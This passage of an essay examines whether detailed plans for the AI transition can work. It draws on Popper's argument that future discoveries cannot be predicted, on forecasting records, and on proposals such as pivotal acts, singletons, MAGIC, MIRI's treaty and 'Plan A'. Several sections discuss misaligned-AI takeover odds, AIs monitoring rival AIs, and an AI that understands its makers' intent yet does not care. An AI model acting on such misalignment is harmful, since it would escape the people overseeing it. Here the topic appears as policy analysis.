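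Before then, weaker AI systems can search for flaws in a draft treaty, help inspectors spot undeclared data centres and compare more options than a human team could. Planners will have better tools later, which is a good reason to put off decisions that can wait. These tools will help less with the decisions that have to be made first. If Acemoglu and his co-authors are right, relying on AI may also mean that the people who must check its advice learn less about the subject themselves.

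If a superintelligence could not escape the knowledge problem, that would not settle whether detailed plans for the AI transition can work. Governments can limit the number of chips in a data centre without knowing what people would pay for consumer goods. Nor would it rule out a superintelligence taking control. Drago and Laine note that many governments have ruled a territory while badly mismanaging it. Acemoglu similarly blames the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s on what Stalin did with his information rather than on a lack of it.

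## Can anyone plan around discoveries that have not been made?

People who plan the AI transition today have to decide without knowing what researchers, or later AI systems, will discover. Popper thought that neither a person nor a machine could get round this. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which runs roughly like this:

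1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Historicism, the search for laws that would allow such predictions, therefore has a mistaken aim.

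Popper's main target was Marxism. His argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which he defends by saying that people cannot know today what they will first know tomorrow. Anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

In 1982 Popper also published what he claimed was a stricter proof that no scientist or "calculating machine" can scientifically predict its own future results. Roughly, he argued that a machine would have to do the work leading to a result before it could announce the result. An outsider who knows more might do better, so a superintelligence might foresee what human scientists were about to find. But it couldn't foresee its own discoveries, and today's planners have no such outsider to ask.

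### Blueprints and single institutions

Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer in a 1940 lecture, which *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reprints. The utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the ideal society and then starts to build it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts.

He gives several reasons to prefer piecemeal work. Nobody has experience of rebuilding a whole society. The work would take so long that people's ideals will change along the way, and the steps already taken may lead away from what they want by then. Rulers who push through a blueprint also have to ignore many complaints, so they lose their best way of finding out whether the plan is working.

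A utopian can reply that engineers design entire factories in advance. Popper answers that they can do so because they and others have already made mistakes on earlier machines. Apollo fits this fairly well, since NASA practised docking in Earth orbit before it tried it near the Moon. People designing an AI transition have long experience of inspecting factories to draw on, but none of governing alongside a superintelligence.

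Popper's distinction is hard to apply, though. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political books. He also says in the lecture that setting up institutions to prevent armed aggression between states is "not even a very difficult problem". So a plan can be international without being utopian in his sense. A treaty on AI chips could count as one new institution, but a plan that also settles who governs after superintelligence probably could not.

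The physicist David Deutsch took Popper's point further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims about what nobody can know yet. He writes that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not even consider them unlikely. Such unimagined discoveries are a worse problem for a planner than unlikely events, which can at least be included in a calculation.

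One of Deutsch's examples is colour television. In the 1970s a colleague told him that the sets were doomed because their screens needed europium, a rare element, and the known reserves would run out after a few hundred million more sets. The arithmetic may have been right, but manufacturers later switched to screens that worked differently.

Deutsch concludes that people should prepare for unknown dangers by getting richer and learning faster, rather than by trying to avoid every risk. Critics of Plan A can use this argument against delay as well as against detailed plans. But it depends on people surviving their mistakes long enough to learn from them, which the plan's defenders doubt.

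### What a forecaster can know

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people don't know now, then nobody knows them now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam answers wrong, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor hasn't shown that the exam will include any such questions, just as Popper hasn't shown by logic alone that there will be discoveries nobody foresaw.

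The objection seems right, but it does not help a planner much. Mises Wire itself considers it likely that unforeseen knowledge will influence history. That likelihood gives planners reason to leave room for surprises, even without a logical proof.

A more useful objection is that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people expected television without knowing how to build it. Forecasters can also extend a trend, and for decades they could expect computer chips to improve without knowing which inventions would be responsible. Popper allowed for some of this. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out historical forecasts only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome.

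He also distinguished trends from laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) argues that forecasters can never be sure they have identified all those conditions. A forecaster may therefore know roughly how fast AI will improve on some measure, but not what researchers will discover or when the trend will change. A detailed plan for the AI transition usually has to make assumptions about all three.

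### What people expected in the 2010s

In June 2016 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, published its technical goals. It wanted a way to measure its progress, a household robot, a single agent that could play many different games, and an agent that could make good use of language. Nothing in the list suggested that language would matter far more than the robot. OpenAI released its first GPT language model two years later and had closed its robotics team by 2021.

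The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the decade's best-known book on the subject, considered several routes to superintelligence, including scanning a human brain in fine detail and running it as software. Bostrom worried a good deal about how programmers could give human values to an AI built from scratch, since no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. He thought an AI might have to learn its values instead.

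Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI developers instead mostly harness intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", in which they train a model to predict a huge body of data. Nobody had to define happiness in code, because the models picked up the ordinary meaning of the word from human writing. Bostrom's problem remained, since he also pointed out that an AI could understand what its makers meant and still not care. But much of the effort in a ten-year plan from 2014 to write values into code would have gone into the wrong version of the problem.

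Deutsch made a similar mistake, at least in part. In a 2012 essay, he compared trying to build AGI without first understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. He doesn't regard today's chatbots as AGI, so he can say he hasn't been proved wrong. But companies have built systems that prove famous open conjectures while understanding only a little of how those systems do it.

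### How two detailed forecasts did

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He forecast the coming years one at a time and got a lot right. He expected language models to reason step by step in writing, companies to use more computing power on each answer, training runs to cost $100 million, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips.

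He also made mistakes. He greatly overestimated how much AI would be used for propaganda and persuasion, and he underestimated how much it would add to economic growth. He expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

These results don't refute Popper, because Kokotajlo did not have to foresee a new kind of AI. GPT-3, a large language model, had come out in 2020, and people had already seen early signs of most of what he got right. He worked out what would happen if companies scaled up an existing method and many more people used it. That took skill, since few other forecasters managed it.

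Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, followed this with *AI 2027* in April 2025. At Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than in the scenario. But its most important predictions, including superintelligence by the end of 2027, are not due yet, and Plan A now forecasts superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes.

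In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

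Most of that gap probably reflects the difference between tidy test problems and real work. Horizons estimated from benchmarks for the same models were also too long, by 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Dividing *AI 2027*'s ratios by these leaves its horizons about three times too long on the benchmarks themselves. If horizons double every three and a half months, the scenario was only about half a year early by that measure. It was far less accurate about what AI could do in ordinary office work, which matters more for a plan that has to specify when jobs will disappear.

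### A trend that broke

Even the doubling time has changed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about three and a half months for recent models, which means time horizons grow roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold.

A bigger break came in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every word, or piece of a word, in a test text. A lower loss means better predictions.

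In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss on some of its own code for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2 per cent a year at the old rate and rises by about 17 per cent a year at the new one.

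Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. These are formulas that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs, and a common form is

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above E. If the loss above E starts at 1 and computation grows tenfold each year, that loss falls by 0.109 in the first year, 0.097 in the second and 0.086 in the third. These improvements get smaller each year, whereas OpenAI's improvements got much bigger.

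In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that needs no change in the scaling laws. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, anyone who extended the line for 2022–25 was unknowingly assuming that OpenAI's engineering troubles would continue. That would be a good example of Jordan's point about hidden conditions.

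The break could also be partly an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test text was short. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the curve. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that two broader measures of capability did not break from trend when the loss did.

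Capabilities have also jumped when loss barely moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures around the time models using this discovery appeared, but not on a fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

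So a planner who had tracked only loss would have missed the most important advance of 2024 and been surprised again in 2026. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, the planner would not have known which capabilities to expect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on it.

### Plans that can wait for an answer

Planners can avoid some of these guesses by making a step depend on what people find. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies set limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Nobody would have to predict when that will happen or which research will make it possible. The agreed triggers that Vitalik Buterin suggested work similarly.

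This kind of plan still has to specify what to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Under a limit based on loss alone, GPT-4o and o3 would have counted as about equally capable. The companies would therefore need a way to change the measure when they discover a new method of improving models, much as governments added chemicals to the Montreal Protocol.

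Governments can take other steps that depend very little on how AI works, such as protecting whistleblowers, guarding data centres and finding out who owns the chips. These would have been useful whether AI had turned out to be a household robot, a scanned brain or a language model. Counting chips does rely on one fact about AI, though, that training a dangerous system takes a lot of them. Alexander accepts that better chips and algorithms could eventually make that false.

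Some steps in Plan A also depend on AI staying much as it is now. They rely on people being able to read a model's written reasoning, and on the hope that today's alignment methods will partly work on systems as capable as the best humans. Those assumptions are reasonable in 2026, but it was also reasonable in 2016 to expect household robots, and that expectation turned out to be wrong.

The plan's dates are somewhat flexible. Alexander says that 2040 is a guess, and that people should hand over powers such as control of nuclear weapons only once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned. If the AIs then need until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would let them take that long. But before the handover, the governments can't wait indefinitely. Alexander thinks their agreement might last only a decade or two, because arms control treaties tend to collapse and a hidden AI project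 could eventually catch up. A plan that waits for a discovery can therefore avoid Popper's objection but still fail if the treaty ends before anyone makes the discovery.

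## Do pivotal acts, singletons and AI monopolies repeat the pattern?

Because treaties can collapse, some people want to put control of AI where no rival can challenge it, in a single laboratory, world authority or international body. High modernism requires both a design for society and the power to impose it, and several of these proposals contain hardly any design, even though concentrating control this way looks like central planning at its most extreme.

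### One laboratory acts alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the first people to build a safe AGI may have to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes his reasoning in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that if a careful laboratory builds a safe system and leaves its rivals alone, one of them will build an unsafe system within months. He adds that nobody can stop the rivals with today's tools, and that an AI strong enough to stop them is also strong enough to be dangerous. He concludes that there are "no pivotal weak acts". His usual example is having the AI destroy the world's advanced chips, which he says he chose to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

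A pivotal act could be gentler than that. One of Critch's readers would rather use AI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human minds, which could watch AI projects everywhere and step in before anything went wrong.

The idea of a pivotal act includes almost no institutional design. The laboratory's staff would decide when to act, and no voter or court would have a say. The idea also leaves open what happens afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific*, one commenter points out that a delay of a few years counts as a pivotal act only if somebody also has a plan for using them.

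Leaving so much open protects the idea from Hayek's objection, since destroying chips takes little knowledge of the economy. But the laboratory needs to know that its AI will do what it is told, and it has to be right the first time.

Critch's own objection, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), is that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts one. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property. These employees would distrust outsiders, so outsiders would stop cooperating with them. As the staff grew, they would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they ever got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

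People also change jobs, so rivals would find out, fear for their own safety and race harder. Critch thinks a chief executive should also be nervous about employing such people, because they might decide that the greater good required acting against the company.

He accepts that humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to prepare it. A company that develops alarming capabilities can show them to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help regulate everyone. He calls the result a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change.

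Critch's critics answer that he assumes the outsiders will listen. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", since people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they have given up on persuading governments. Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounds milder only because it is vague. Critch had imagined a worldwide network that would disable any computer running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, and what they would do to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers.

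Another reader, replying to Critch, objected to making the subject shameful because, if only a pivotal act can prevent a catastrophe, people who have never dared to discuss one will either do nothing or rush into a bad plan. The reader also distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. American regulators reduced the harm from faulty COVID-19 tests by restricting tests early in the pandemic, but the reader thinks the resulting shortage did much more harm.

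These replies show that a pivotal act might be necessary, but not that a laboratory could prepare one without the effects Critch describes. If the laboratory is open about its intention, it frightens its rivals, and if it keeps the intention secret, nobody outside can point out mistakes in the plan.

### A world with one decision-maker

A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act and kept its power afterwards might become what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a world democracy or a world dictatorship. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not. The AI race may be one such problem, because a company that wants everyone to slow down still loses ground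 if it slows down alone.

He took the idea further in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions have been good or mixed. A "black ball" is an invention that would destroy civilisation by default, as nuclear bombs might have done if anyone could make one at home. Bostrom thinks a world that drew a black ball could survive only if it greatly changed how it governs itself. It might need policing good enough to stop almost any individual from using the invention, and global governance strong enough to stop states from using it.

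To illustrate such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. These officers could know what every person was doing at any moment, which is far more than Scott's officials wanted to know when they asked who owned each field.

Bostrom asks what people would have to accept if a black ball appeared. He doesn't recommend setting up this system now, and he acknowledges that it could make a tyranny much harder to remove. His argument is hard to fault as a conditional, but it is much less useful for deciding when to start, because nobody can know in advance which discovery will be the black ball. Governments that wait for the discovery may build the system too late, but building it early creates an instrument of tyranny to guard against a danger that may never come.

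### One AI project for the whole world

Other proposals would have governments set up the controlling body by treaty. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) suggest making one secure international facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Companies could keep developing narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

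MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first to be scientific and medical discoveries.

Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for disclosing secrets. As evidence that such secrecy can work, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its nature secret while employing about 130,000 people. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

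The proposal has no rule for deciding when a system is safe enough. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. The outcome would depend heavily on which leaders and experts made that judgement, and on what happened if they disagreed.

### A ban run by two governments

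The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence with present methods. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* rejects the idea that the "right" people need only build it before the "wrong" people do. The essay calls for governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI development and then halt that development worldwide.

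In November 2025 four members of MIRI's staff published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. Under the council, a technical body would track AI chips, approve medium-sized training runs and decide which research to restrict. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the council could dismiss them at any time.

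Private owners could keep their chips, but they would have to house all except small groups of them in monitored buildings. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Each country would also set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted subjects and to punish those who broke the rules.

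If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including military action as a last resort. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the action. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips first.

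Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, so they also sketch a gradual route that starts with hotlines and voluntary disclosures. There is some public support for the aim. In the conference version of their paper, they cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

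### The match with Scott's four conditions

| Scott's condition | Pivotal act | Singleton with mass surveillance | MAGIC | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials simplify and rearrange society | No | Yes, they could see almost everything people do | Only within AI research | For chips and some researchers |
| High-modernist ideology | Great confidence in one team, but no social blueprint | Weak, because the aim is survival | Moderate, because experts would design safe AI and share its benefits | Weak, because it assumes nobody yet knows how to do this |
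| An authoritarian state forces it through | No state, but power with no legal check | Likely, though a democracy is possible | Depends on the members | Partly, since force is available and one of the two leaders is authoritarian |
| Civil society too weak to resist | Nobody would have time to resist | Surveillance could make it weak | Secrecy would keep the public out | Depends on the country |

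The policed singleton comes closest to Scott's pattern. It might lack the utopian faith he describes, since people could accept it out of fear. But fear may lead officials to ignore complaints almost as readily as faith does, and a government that could watch everyone could easily stop organised opposition.

A pivotal act fits Scott's pattern badly because the disasters he describes took years of administration. Soviet officials had to run the farms after they seized them. A laboratory might finish its act in days, so a failure would look more like an industrial accident than collectivisation. Scott's conditions would become relevant if the laboratory stayed in charge and began to govern.

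MAGIC may be most dangerous if it succeeds. While it only did research, it would rearrange one small part of the world. Hausenloy and colleagues expect member states to share out the gains if it built systems that could do most jobs. Whoever set the terms for sharing them would make decisions about whole economies, and the proposal describes no institution for that.

A ban need not redesign society. Keeping people from building one kind of machine is closer to stopping an epidemic, which Scott accepts as a job for central direction, than to planning a city. But MIRI's treaty would make some people legible. Governments would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, so at first this would affect few people. But if researchers kept finding ways to train dangerous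 models with less computing power, inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that kind of monitoring, and they give this as a main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but think the present course is worse. They write that if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a serious argument for the ban, but it doesn't make the treaty's powers any safer in the hands of a government that already jails its critics.

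### The atomic plans of 1946

Governments have considered an international monopoly on a dangerous technology before. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked a panel of five to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the panel, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the science.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. Countries could do safe work under licence. Anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The panel had first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry under international inspection. It decided that this would fail, because every country would be a short step from a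 bomb and inspectors would have to judge what its engineers intended.

The authority would also do research, so that its staff would understand new dangers at least as well as anyone trying to evade the authority. It would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

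Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and it did not want foreign inspectors or an authority in which Western countries could outvote it. That July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

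Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer would have worked. Baruch's terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but he had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and might have refused any deal that stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Governments then improvised. Britain, France and China also built bombs, and the superpowers accumulated tens of thousands. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to inspect countries' facilities, not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, now has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scher and colleagues consider this record not good enough, because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

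The failure to create the Atomic Development Authority shows how hard it is to set up a monopoly when one side has the technology and neither trusts the other to go first. Because the Authority never operated, its history cannot show whether a monopoly would have worked. An AI treaty might be slightly easier in this respect, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still lose its lead.

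The panel also got some of the science wrong. It hoped that the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium, altering them so that countries could run reactors but not easily make bombs. Within weeks, a group of government scientists explained that denaturing alone would not remove the danger. Uranium also proved far more common than American officials had believed, which would have made it harder to control. The panel had expected knowledge to change and wanted the authority to be able to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work, a power it would have needed almost at once.

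MAGIC is close to the 1946 design, since one body would do all the dangerous work. MIRI's treaty relies on inspection, which Lilienthal's panel rejected, but it avoids one of the panel's worries. Inspectors would not have to guess a country's reasons for a giant training run, because such runs would be banned for everyone.

### Noticing and correcting mistakes

A laboratory planning a pivotal act would have almost nobody to correct it. Its staff might not discover that their AI was misaligned until they used it. If the AI worked but the decision to act was wrong, the damage might be partly reversible. Scher and colleagues suggest that if chips and chip factories disappeared, a country could take a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. Rivals could then resume AI development, so the laboratory would have to act again or keep permanent control. Making the act's protection last longer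 would also prolong the effects of any mistake in it.

A singleton could hold elections, permit a free press and let regions try different policies. People could then replace bad leaders without breaking up the world order. But they would have no independent country to compare the singleton with, whereas Germans could compare a spruce plantation with an old mixed forest. By definition, the singleton could also defeat any threat to its supremacy, including a justified movement to abolish it.

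MAGIC's default is sensible: it stops when it cannot prove that a system is safe. But the proof would be hard to check, because rival laboratories could not repeat the work and MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make it somewhat less secure. The network would help a good deal if the laboratories were free to share their disagreements with one another and with the governments in charge.

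MIRI's treaty has the most provisions for correcting errors. The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits still made sense. Whistleblowers could report violations and receive asylum abroad. All members would meet every three years to review the treaty. If a limit proved too loose, the director-general could tighten it immediately for thirty days.

But after that, the change would lapse unless both the United States and China approved it. Relaxing an overly strict limit would also need both countries' approval. Either country could therefore preserve a mistake that suited it. Either could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the council approves these by consensus. Scher and colleagues keep the veto, which Baruch tried to abolish and got no treaty. They rely on each country's spies, and ultimately its armed forces, to deal with cheating. Smaller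 countries could suggest amendments, but the United States and China could rewrite the treaty without their consent.

The ban would leave most of how the transition ends undecided. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting it, such as a field of alignment research with years of proven success, but they leave the details open. They give one sentence to their last stage, in which the world safely builds superintelligence. They therefore don't have to guess at discoveries that nobody has made, but two governments, with vetoes and a monitored stock of the world's AI chips, would decide what to do next.

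## How does the most detailed AI plan stand up to the objection?

MIRI's draft treaty barely covers how superintelligence would be built. Plan A covers that and the decade before it, so critics of designed endgames have much more to attack. Its core is fairly simple. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that would give the United States and China time to make AI safe without either worrying that the other was racing ahead.

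### How the deal would work

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plan as it stood in October 2026. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election. The president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China agrees, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first.

The two governments start by looking for chips. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales, beginning with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s. (The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, is the plan's unit of computing power.) Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies are not allowed to train new models that year, but people can keep using existing ones.

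Chip factories then sell only to licensed customers, and nearly all chips, old and new, go to data centres that the other side can audit. Each government can see what the other's chips are doing through monitoring devices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, software would eventually let either government halt them.

The estimate that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips comes from Scott Alexander's introduction to the plan. Hamamoto points out that the main text puts the missing share lower, at about 1 per cent. In the plan, investigators find half of those missing chips with satellite images, then offer cash and an amnesty to whoever holds the rest. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports the project's calculation that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to turn it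 into a decisive advantage.

Training resumes in 2030. Companies must publish nearly all their AI research, and both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities. Regulators push companies to use more chips instead of inventing better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Companies buy and sell permits for chips and robots, and the permit fees pay for a dividend to every American adult.

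To make mutually assured compute destruction a credible threat, each superpower also builds its new data centres where the other could easily attack them. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, so a government that broke the deal would expect to lose its own chips.

In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and regulators pause further increases in its capabilities. Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment, while AIs from rival companies watch for anything suspicious. In 2040 regulators begin to loosen the limits. People hand over so many institutions and machines to AIs that they could no longer switch everything off. The authors write that even in this success story, the plan works "only in the nick of time".

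### The authors' own odds

In Axios' *First look* (2026), the lead author, Thomas Larsen, calls the present course a "really scary status quo". He and the four colleagues who gave estimates all rate a continued race as the likeliest path, though none puts it above 50 per cent. Hamamoto reports these estimates from one of the plan's supplements:

| Plan | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Leads to a great future | Happens at all |
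|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down with China and verify it | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The first two columns of figures are median guesses by one author, Eli Lifland. They assume that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range among five authors. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than the others listed here.

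That judgement depends on how dangerous a race would be, which the authors disagree about. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the world a 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55 per cent. All their figures for Plan A lie between 70 and 81 per cent. The plan would therefore raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's.

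Friedman cites another of the project's estimates, a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Combined with the odds that the plan happens at all, this leaves about a 2 to 8 per cent chance that governments make the deal and keep it in good order for a decade. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that breakdown is a bigger danger than hidden AI projects and that people underrate it.

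Friedman finds these admissions honest but damaging. He thinks a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change that the policy needs. Kokotajlo answers, in a reply Zvi reprints, that it's "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen. Greenblatt adds that a partial or badly run version of the policy would still help.

A late collapse of the deal could be dangerous. By the scenario's figures, the world would have about 200 times as much computing power by 2034 as when the deal began. If the deal then failed, the race would resume with all those chips, a danger that critics compare to dry tinder. The plan's main safeguard is the threat to destroy data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this would hold, because the United States could copy its models and algorithms out of the data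 centres before losing them. The threat would then deter a government only while it believed that racing was too dangerous, and a later president might not believe that.

### Is there room for trial and error?

Séb Krier objects that Plan A is central planning, with "a cadre of elites" choosing which research to permit, capping the world's chips and robots, and creating artificial scarcity. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that anyone would be in charge. Krier had quoted the authors' remark that no central planner has the authority to regulate AI worldwide, which they say they meant as a constraint to work within, not a fault to correct. Private companies would each look for their own way to align AI, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices. The authors expect companies to have a few months at most to try different methods without a deal, compared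 with ten years under Plan A.

The authors have the stronger argument on alignment. In a race, each company learns in secret and has little time to use what it learns. Alexander says they expect Plan A to produce about ten companies by 2035, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Ten companies that can read one another's results should find mistakes faster than two or three that can't.

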